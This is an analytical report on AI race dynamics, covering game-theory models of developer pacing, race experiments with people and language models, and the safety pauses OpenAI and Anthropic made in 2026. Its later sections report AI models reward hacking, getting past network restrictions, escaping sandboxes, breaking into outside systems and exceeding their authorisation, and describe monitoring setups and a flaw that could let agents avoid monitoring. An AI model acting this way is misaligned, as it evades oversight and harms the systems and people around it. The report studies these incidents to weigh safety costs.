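In Gan's model, developers choose a speed once and never react to each other. Real developers can watch their rivals and change speed in response, which lets them reward restraint and punish a lack of it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two developers that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable system stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that limit, a disaster may occur at any time and end both developers' profits.

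A developer that paces advances at speed *g*, exactly as fast as safety research allows. The safety tax is the growth it gives up by moving at speed *g* instead of at speed 1. A developer's profits grow at a rate α as its own system improves and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's improves.

The outcome depends on the hazard, λ, which is easiest to follow if it is constant beyond the safe limit. Two developers that race together, instead of pacing together, each gain extra profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A leader that races, instead of pacing while its rival races, gains (1 − g)α, which is more because the rival's progress no longer depends on its choice. These two gains mark the boundaries between three situations:

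| Hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

An outcome "can last" if it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh extend the result to a hazard that rises as the systems get further ahead of safety research. They do this by converting the rising hazard into an equivalent constant rate.

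When the hazard is low, both developers earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so competition is not really the obstacle. Neither would want a binding agreement to pace, even if somebody offered to enforce it. Only people who would suffer from a disaster without sharing the profits would want such an agreement. When the hazard is high, the leader slows down even if its rival never will, because a short period of safety is worth more to it than the lead it gives up.

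Between these extremes, the developers face a stag hunt like the one in Dalrymple's payoff table, and each will pace only if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival paces after catching up, slowing down was the right choice. The possible loss is small, but it is enough to keep the leader racing if it expects its rival to race.

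The threat of a permanent race can then sustain mutual restraint. Both developers pace as long as both have always paced, and if either speeds up, both race from then on. A developer that speeds up gains a temporary advantage but then faces a permanent race and its risk of disaster. If it prefers permanent pacing to permanent racing, it has no reason to cheat. This works even if neither developer cares about the public and no government enforces the arrangement.

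The arrangement requires a developer that is ahead to wait while its rival catches up. If safety research is too far behind, waiting sacrifices too much growth and the leader's existing systems remain dangerous throughout, so it keeps racing. Developers that postpone pacing may therefore lose the option. Faster safety research reduces the sacrifice and makes pacing worthwhile at lower levels of hazard, but it does not guarantee pacing. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance beyond the safe limit, two developers can still get stuck in a race even when safety research is almost as fast as racing.

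Each developer also needs to see what the other is doing. Developers keep their newest models private for a while, so one can race without its rival noticing. If the secrecy lasts for a period *L*, the developer that races gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the safe pace as a fraction of full speed. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but that won't erase the lead. With six months of secrecy and a safe pace of half the full speed, the lead is worth three months of racing.

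The length of time developers keep their models secret matters only when the hazard is between the two boundaries. Below the lower boundary, developers race even with perfect information. Above the upper one, pacing can last no matter how long they keep their models secret. In between, if the hazard never rises above the upper boundary, pacing lasts only when the period of secrecy is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on unreleased models, since this would shorten that period.

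The model probably understates the problem, because it assumes that an unreleased system brings its developer no profit and poses no danger. A company that used such a system to speed up its own research would gain a larger lead than L(1 − g). The model also assumes that both developers know the true hazard. In practice they may disagree about it, and one that believed the hazard was below the lower boundary would race whatever the other believed. The willingness to pay a safety tax then depends on the most sceptical developer able to compete.

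Gan agrees with Fudenberg and Koh that a developer may race even when it would prefer everyone to slow down. They disagree about whether it can stop racing without a common rule, mainly because they make different assumptions about what developers can see and do. Gan's result fits an industry in which no company can observe or respond to a rival's change of speed in time, while Fudenberg and Koh's fits one with two companies that can do both. With more than two companies, a threat to race is harder to use effectively, because the punishment for one cheat would also fall on every developer that had kept its word.

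### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested such behaviour with people. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Participants played in pairs, each representing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half.

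In each round, players also received 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player received 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

Only the winner risked losing everything for having chosen Unsafe. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%.

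A race of nine rounds, the expected length, shows why players are tempted to choose Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 27 each, because each will probably lose everything. But a player who chooses Unsafe once, against an opponent who always chooses Safe, wins the prize with a less than 7% risk of losing everything, and can expect about 103.

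Participants chose Unsafe often, and the size of the risk made little difference. From the second round on, they chose it 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had wrongly predicted in advance that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a separate test of people's appetite for risk would predict who chose Unsafe. They added the 10% group later. The higher rate of Unsafe choices in that group was statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in their regressions.

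The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's next move. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent chose Unsafe as after the opponent chose Safe. This fits the idea that cuts in safety lead rivals to make their own, and it suggests that restraint can spread too.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, which the researchers attribute to a fear of losing the race. But the effect appeared clearly only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. It barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113). It disappeared or reversed after a player's own Unsafe move. The researchers planned neither this analysis nor the one of opponents' moves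 before collecting the data, and they present both as exploratory. An opponent's move may also reflect what happened earlier in the race, so neither result establishes a cause.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game and compared their choices with those of 340 of the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

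The models also differed in what best predicted their moves. The best predictor was the opponent's previous move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the distance between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two Gemini models. When the researchers sorted the games into eleven typical patterns of play, people showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33% of its decisions when it was last and 20% when it was leading, consistent with the title of the human study. The pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, with the model choosing Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading.

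Such choices may not reflect any strategy. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven, on its grasp of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven models may have done better, but plausible moves don't show that they did. Language model simulations are therefore a poor substitute for evidence about people, and a worse one for evidence about companies.

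### From a game to a company

The human experiment cannot show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant had a competitor. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition. Unsafe moves also earned more in every round, separate from the prize, so some players may have chosen them for that money. Comparing these players with people who played the same game alone would help separate the two motives.

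A setback in the game hurt only the winner who had taken the risk. In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, a catastrophe ruins every developer, including the careful ones, which gives rivals a common interest in slowing down. Because the experiment left out this shared danger, its low rates of Safe play are weak evidence that real developers could not restrain each other. Players also knew the exact risk and saw each other's moves after every round, whereas developers disagree about the risk and hide much of their work.

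Each player decided alone, in a game that lasted about 20 minutes and paid a bonus of at most £5. A developer's decision involves executives, a board, investors and engineers. A developer can also negotiate with rivals, ask a government for a common rule, or buy a competitor, none of which the players could do. The players were also anonymous, so choosing Unsafe could not damage their reputations.

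## What does it achieve when one developer slows down alone?

A developer that slows down alone makes its own systems less dangerous. It may also change how fast its rivals go, and may persuade governments and the public that the danger is real. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that a developer pausing alone could fall years behind and drop out of the leading group without making anyone safer. They offer no calculation, and in Gan's models the world would be somewhat safer, though the developer would lose a lot.

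### The effect on danger

In Gan's three-developer race, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one developer cuts its research on stronger models from 50% of its compute to 0.06%, the common rule's level, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three made the same cut as the first developer, it would fall to 6%. One developer's cut therefore achieves about 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule achieves.

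Most of this reduction comes from the developer's own systems. Each developer creates a third of the hazard when all three race, so by Gan's formula the probability would fall to about 61% even if its rivals did not slow down in response. The rivals' slower pace accounts for only the other four points. Shutting the company down would hardly help more, because two developers at full speed would still create a risk of about 60%.

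A milder cut achieves less. If one developer goes down to 10%, its rivals go to 46% and the probability of catastrophe falls to 68%. It would fall to 52% if every developer went down to 10%.

Slowing down alone cuts a developer's chance of winning the prize for market leadership from one in three to about one in eighty, because a developer at 0.06% finishes after 69 months and its rivals after about 20. Suppose a full-speed race is worth 100 to each developer, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. By Gan's formulas, slowing down alone is then worth about 80 to the developer that does it and about 210 to each rival, while a common rule would be worth about 330 to each developer. The developer that slows down alone therefore ends up worse off than in a full-speed race, even though it is more likely to survive, and its rivals end up better off.

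### Why rivals might speed up

The rivals may not slow down. When one of three developers drops out of contention, the chance of winning rises from a third to nearly a half for each of the others. A month's lead also adds slightly more to that chance in a two-way contest, about 1.9 percentage points instead of 1.7. But a rival that expects to earn more also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives it a reason to be careful.

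Which consideration is stronger depends on the size of the prize. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth 3 units, and each developer will have 1 unit whether or not it wins. A rival's expected total is 2 in the level race and about 2.5 once a competitor drops out. The value of a month's lead falls from 2.5% of that total to 2.25%, so the rival eases off. If the prize were worth only 0.5, the rival's expected total would rise only from 1.17 to 1.25. The value of a month's lead would rise from 0.71% of that total to 0.75%, and the rival would speed up.

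Gan finds that when one developer slows down slightly, its rivals respond by slowing down only if the prize exceeds *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer keeps regardless, where *N* is the number of developers. That multiple is 3 with three developers, 8 with four and 15 with five, so rivals are less likely to slow down when there are more developers. In the baseline, the prize exactly equals this threshold, so a slight slowdown by one developer would leave its rivals' speed unchanged.

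Companies that can watch each other might also respond to a rival's restraint by holding back themselves, as the developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model sometimes do, but only if they expect the rival's restraint to last.

### How long a leader can pause

A developer that is ahead can also pause and restart before anyone catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long such a pause could last for a leading country with one foreign follower. In the baseline, the follower is six months behind, yet the leader can pause for about 12 months.

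The extra time comes from the way the follower makes progress. It does its own research, but it also learns from the leader's advances, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes. If its own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up with a halted leader after

T = ln(1 + u)/δ

months. Here δ is the fraction of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month, and *u* is the follower's progress from that source divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops.

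The 12 months is an assumption, however. Gan takes both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements, then calculates how much the follower must be learning from the leader to match them. In the full model, this is 81% of the follower's initial progress. When Gan doubles the time AI takes to develop, he fits the model to the same two figures again, so the longest pause hardly changes, at 11.9 months.

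The answer changes a lot under other assumptions about the follower. If the follower is still six months behind but gets only 41% of its progress from the leader and does more research of its own, it catches up in 7.6 months. If it has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it, it needs 4.4 months. If better security halves the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, the longest pause increases to about 15 months. Leading companies within one country are probably closer to each other in compute than Gan's two countries are, so a developer should not assume that it has a year.

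The pause's effect depends on how the leader uses it. Gan puts the probability of catastrophe at 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader lowers it to 29% if the leader moves its research compute into safety. If the leader gives all its compute to customers instead, the probability falls only to 71%, and the follower overtakes the leader.

The 29% is close to the 27% that Gan calculates for a year's pause by both countries. But both figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's systems, for example by intervening to defend against them. If the follower also finishes, with its weaker safety research, the leader's pause lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%. The benefit of a year's pause by one side therefore depends heavily on an assumption that nobody can test yet.

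Slowing down gradually can even make matters worse. In one of Gan's cases, the leader caps its own monthly risk, which lowers the danger from its own systems from 75% to 65% but raises the total danger from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when systems are most dangerous. This gives the follower time to build an equally capable system while knowing less than the leader does about how to make it safe.

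### A pause as a warning

A pause might do more good through politics than through any of these effects. Companies can warn of danger at no cost, so officials may suspect a sales pitch. A pause costs a company money and lets competitors gain on it, so a company that did not believe in the danger would have little reason to pause.

How much an official should learn from it depends on why else a company might pause. Take an official who thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has found serious danger. Suppose a developer that had found it would pause 60% of the time, and one that had not would pause 10% of the time. On seeing a pause, the official should raise the estimate to 72%. But if developers often pause for other reasons, such as a disappointing model or a shortage of chips, and the 10% is really 40%, the estimate should rise only to 39%. (All these numbers are invented.)

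Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubts that the warning would work. He led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy that removed its commitment to pause. His main argument is that developers face a wide "grey zone" in which they can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, despite much work, including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

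Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time in this zone. He thinks a company that paused there would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. In an earlier post, *We're Not Ready*, he similarly warned that a partial pause could leave people feeling that its advocates had "cried wolf", and that an even faster race could follow.

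He also argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. Rivals have more reason to accept a common limit if they expect to lose without one, and that reason disappears if the leader has already stopped. He does not rule out a future unilateral pause, but he opposes promising one because whether it would help depends on politics and evidence that nobody can specify beforehand.

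Several readers of the post disagreed. One argued that if nobody can measure the risk well enough to reach scientific agreement, no developer can know that it is acting safely, so the grey zone is a reason for more caution. This is a good argument against building the system, but it does not show that a pause would persuade anyone else. Another reader objected that Karnofsky treats political will as outside developers' control, when they help create it by telling the public whether a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky answered that he did not consider a race inevitable, but that what Anthropic could do about it would depend heavily on circumstances. He also thought that other measures might reduce risk more than slowing down.

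The grey-zone argument is strongest for a company like Anthropic. Officials know that it employs many people who worry about AI, so they would expect it to pause on fairly weak evidence. A pause would convince them that Anthropic was sincere, but not that it was right. They would learn much more if a developer known for dismissing the danger paused. Any developer could also improve its chances of convincing officials by publishing the evidence behind its decision.

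The zone may also have narrowed since Karnofsky wrote. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and another company's systems. A scientific panel set up by the United Nations called this an early warning. Officials can understand a break-in more easily than a disputed test result, so a pause after a break-in would look less like a false alarm. But the incident does not establish how likely a catastrophe is.

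The argument about proposing a draw is stronger against long pauses than short ones. A pause of a few weeks would leave most of a six-month lead, while a 12-month pause would erase it in Gan's baseline. A leader can also propose a common limit without stopping first. One of Karnofsky's critics complained that Anthropic had not even publicly said it would pause if everyone else did.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to a proposal when he wrote that the industry must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were broadly supportive. This is some evidence that a company near the front can get its rivals to listen without pausing. Anthropic and OpenAI then promised outside evaluators permanent access, but that doesn't slow anyone down by itself.

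### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if both hold back than if both race. Gan uses one to model two countries deciding whether to pause. With the illustrative values Gan chose, each country's payoff is 3.2 if it races while the other pauses, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it pauses alone.

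Karnofsky says this picture does not fit today's industry, because some companies not far behind the leaders, which he declines to name, would see another developer's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning".

That observation is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, where each side welcomes the other's restraint because that is how it gets the 3.2. A company can welcome a competitor's withdrawal and still prefer that everyone stop. In Gan's model of three developers, one company's withdrawal roughly doubles what the race is worth to its rivals, but a common rule would more than triple it.

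Karnofsky needs the stronger claim that some companies would rather race than have everyone pause, and he appears to hold it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he rejected the view that everyone wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. A company that valued a pause by everyone at 0.9 instead of 2.5 would prefer the race, worth 1.0, and would turn down even an agreement that nobody could break. The developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model do the same when they think the danger is low.

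His case against pausing alone does not depend on this claim, since rivals would exploit the pause in a true prisoner's dilemma too. The claim matters more for what could replace a lone pause, because companies in a prisoner's dilemma would willingly sign an enforceable agreement, while a company that prefers the race would sign only if a government forced it to.

The public statements of September 2026 are weak evidence against Karnofsky. Leaders of the largest developers said that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone, as people in a prisoner's dilemma would say. But a company that prefers to race could say the same thing to appear responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues also report that others in the industry saw no need to slow down and wanted better engineering instead, which fits Karnofsky's more modest claim that at least some companies are not looking for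 a way out of the race.

A better test would be to offer companies a binding limit on everyone's speed, with credible inspections, and see which supported it. Support would suggest that a company is in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, while opposition would suggest that it prefers the race, unless it still doubted the inspections. Companies' internal plans would help too, particularly any for what they would do if their competitors stopped.

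If one developer actually paused and its rivals slowed down too, that would point to a stag hunt. If they sped up, that would show that they saw an opportunity, but not whether they would have preferred a pause by everyone.

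## What have AI developers paid for safety so far?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work for safety in 2026, mostly for days or weeks at a time. Safety also places smaller daily burdens on them, in extra compute, staff time and harmless requests that their systems refuse by mistake.

### The everyday cost of safeguards

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are automatic filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block help with making weapons. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that the first version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the share of real requests the model refused by 0.38 percentage points.

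For some users, the burden is much higher than that average. The filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for AI models, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A research chemist could therefore have many harmless requests refused while most customers noticed nothing. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so a developer can reduce wrongful refusals by spending more on compute.

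Anthropic published a later version, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. It refused 0.05% of real traffic and added about 1% to compute, mainly because a check that uses very little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a check that uses more. The extra compute needed for this protection fell by more than 90% in a year.

These percentages leave out staff time. Engineers had to build the filters into Anthropic's products and keep both up to date, while other staff dealt with complaints, judged requests for exemptions and made sure partners selling Claude ran the same filters. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company's written policy with getting so many departments to cooperate, but is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The policy also led Anthropic to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes a model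 harder to steal. He worries that this work drew staff away from duller security work that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

OpenAI's newest safeguards use more compute. The company now monitors its stronger models whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and refer anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models. If running those models took up a quarter of a developer's compute, monitoring would add 5% to the total, as much as all safety research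 initially receives in Gan's model.

Customers bear some of the burden too. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Anthropic's customers lost access to its latest models when the company suspended them in June 2026, the same month it had opened one of them, Mythos, to more than 150 organisations. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, the head of an email-security company said he saw no clear need to restrict Mythos yet, though he thought later models might justify it.

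### The pauses of 2026

Other pauses interrupted the developers' own research or delayed a release:

| Developer and date | What stopped | Length | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Training of Mythos Preview, which went back to an earlier point | Three days of training lost | Signs of cheating |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to training environments | About a month | Faulty environments |
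| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | More than two weeks | The break-in and early evidence about Astra |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Varied by project | Written threshold |
| Anthropic, August | Cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for most environments | Break-ins during evaluations |
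| OpenAI, September | Training and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | An agent got past internet restrictions |
| OpenAI, September | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Failures in internal tests |

Anthropic was paying for safety before any of the summer's break-ins became public. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company discarded three days of training in February because the model was learning to collect rewards without doing its tasks properly. For example, the model added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

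By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is doing. During the April freeze, it rebuilt the system and found problems in over 10% of the environments. Some of the tasks were broken, and a developer with no interest in safety would also have wanted to repair those, so the month was partly ordinary maintenance.

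In the same period, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. If each engineer was away for two months, the company gave up about 25 person-years of product development.

Anthropic later tested what can go wrong without such repairs by training a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its isolated test environment and attack other systems. None of the public models Anthropic tested the same way behaved as badly. This is good evidence that faulty environments are dangerous, but it does not measure how much danger the month of repairs removed, because Anthropic trained the test model to be a bad case.

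### OpenAI's summer slowdown

After a model designed to work for long periods took actions that its users had not wanted, OpenAI paused internal access to it. In a post of 20 July, OpenAI said it had replayed some of those situations with a new monitoring system, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions.

The larger slowdown followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, while smaller-scale training and other research continued.

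OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute. That is small for a company of OpenAI's size, and it excludes the engineering work and the delay, which probably cost far more.

A written rule played a larger part in the case of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's RSP, calls a model's cyber capabilities "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 18 August, a significant number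 of Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It released the model two days later (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), less than four weeks after the first warning. Without the original release date, nobody outside the company can tell how much of that time was delay.

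OpenAI published some evidence of what it gained from the delay. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. Astra also differs from Sol in many ways, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the delay.

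Anthropic's August pauses had a similar cause. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations, because another organisation had left internet access open by mistake. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own, until it had added more layers of protection. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a filter to catch models trying to escape. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still paused pending human review or a better filter.

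### The September pause and the shelved model

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past the company's internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. In response, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company also decided not to resume training one model. Abandoning a model may cost more than the pause, since the developer loses the work already done on it.

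Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, suggested a different cause for the pause. OpenAI announced it on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Lawmakers and technical experts were already pressing developers to slow down. OpenAI's explanation fits the dates better, because the company later counted 11 days from the start of the pause to 1 October, which puts the start on the day of the chatbot incident. Outside pressure may still have affected how much work OpenAI stopped, or how publicly it did so.

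OpenAI used the 11-day pause to have teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The agents found ways to escape their isolated environments and reach the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models, this time without internet access. The exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites depend on, so some of the benefit went to people outside the company.

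Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

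The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The decision costs OpenAI sales, but customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a developer concerned only with profit might also have held the model back.

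### Did a written policy slow anyone down?

In February 2026, before most of these events, Karnofsky predicted that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. OpenAI's slowdown was unilateral. Days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its latest report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Whether the prediction was right therefore depends on how much OpenAI slowed down and why.

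The delay was small by most measures. If the summer halt had set back OpenAI's entire research programme by two weeks, it would have cost about 1.4% of the company's expected earnings in Gan's baseline. The actual setback was probably smaller, because much work continued. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Researchers may have run more small experiments because the largest run was on hold, so the record does not prove that progress was unaffected, but it is hard to reconcile with a severe slowdown. For comparison, Kolly and Segerie expected Dalrymple's plan for formal guarantees to require a halt of at least a year.

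The cause of the summer pause is harder to establish. In September, OpenAI said the pause carried out its commitment to respond to unacceptable risks, including by slowing or stopping. But that commitment is so general that OpenAI could also have kept it by adding safeguards without pausing. The Hugging Face incident explains the timing much better than the commitment does, and OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework.

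Astra is the best evidence against Karnofsky's view. OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold in advance, found that a model might have reached it, and stopped work that did not meet the stricter requirements. But OpenAI's agents had broken into another company only weeks earlier. That incident might have led OpenAI to tighten security even without the threshold, and it might also have made OpenAI more cautious about the threshold.

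Karnofsky's forecast has held so far, mainly because he limited it to significant slowdowns. The experience with Astra suggests that a written threshold can cause a delay of some weeks, which is more than his wording might lead readers to expect. The forecast would be clearly refuted if a developer held back a commercially ready model for several months because of a written threshold, with no recent incident to explain the decision, while a rival released something similar.

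### How far companies kept their White House promises

The pauses involve two companies that talk a great deal about safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the eight commitments that the US government obtained from a wider group of AI companies in 2023. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model.

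The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 specific actions, such as having outsiders test a model. A company received one point for each action if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had taken that action. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team then discussed the disagreements.

The average score was 53%, and no company did everything:

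| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

(The paper lists Adobe at 37%, but its averages for groups of companies are correct only if Adobe scored 50%.)

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Membership may have helped, since the association publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, but its members are also large companies that build their own advanced models. Some of the others mostly use models built elsewhere, so promises to protect model weights were a poor fit for them.

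Scores varied even more between promises. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound so that people can recognise them. That figure is inflated because companies that made no such products received full marks, but the eight that did make them still averaged 84%. On rewarding outsiders who report flaws, the average was 34%. On protecting model weights it was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 23% for this promise, which does not fit the scores of the individual companies.)

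All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments. This is roughly what one would expect if companies keep the easiest promises first.

A zero, however, means only that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, companies had not promised to publish what they did, and a company that protects its model weights well has good reason to keep the details secret. The low score for security is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than the low score for flaw reporting, because a reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it. In other respects the scoring was generous. Meta received the point for protecting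 children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scores also don't measure what the promises changed. A company may have already been testing its models before 2023 and carried on, in which case keeping its promise cost it nothing.

### Contracts, investors and the price of waiting

Delay becomes more expensive as developers commit more money in advance. Anthropic's contracts for compute total up to $517 billion, according to press reports. If we assume the payments are spread evenly over ten years, the company would owe about $1 billion a week, whether or not it was training anything. During a pause, a developer could still use the compute to serve customers or do safety research, but it would have to wait longer for the stronger models whose sales are supposed to pay for the contracts.

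These commitments kept growing while OpenAI was slowing down. In the August newsletter that covered its slowdown, OpenAI also announced that it had joined an Ohio data-centre project of about 8 gigawatts, roughly the output of eight large nuclear reactors.

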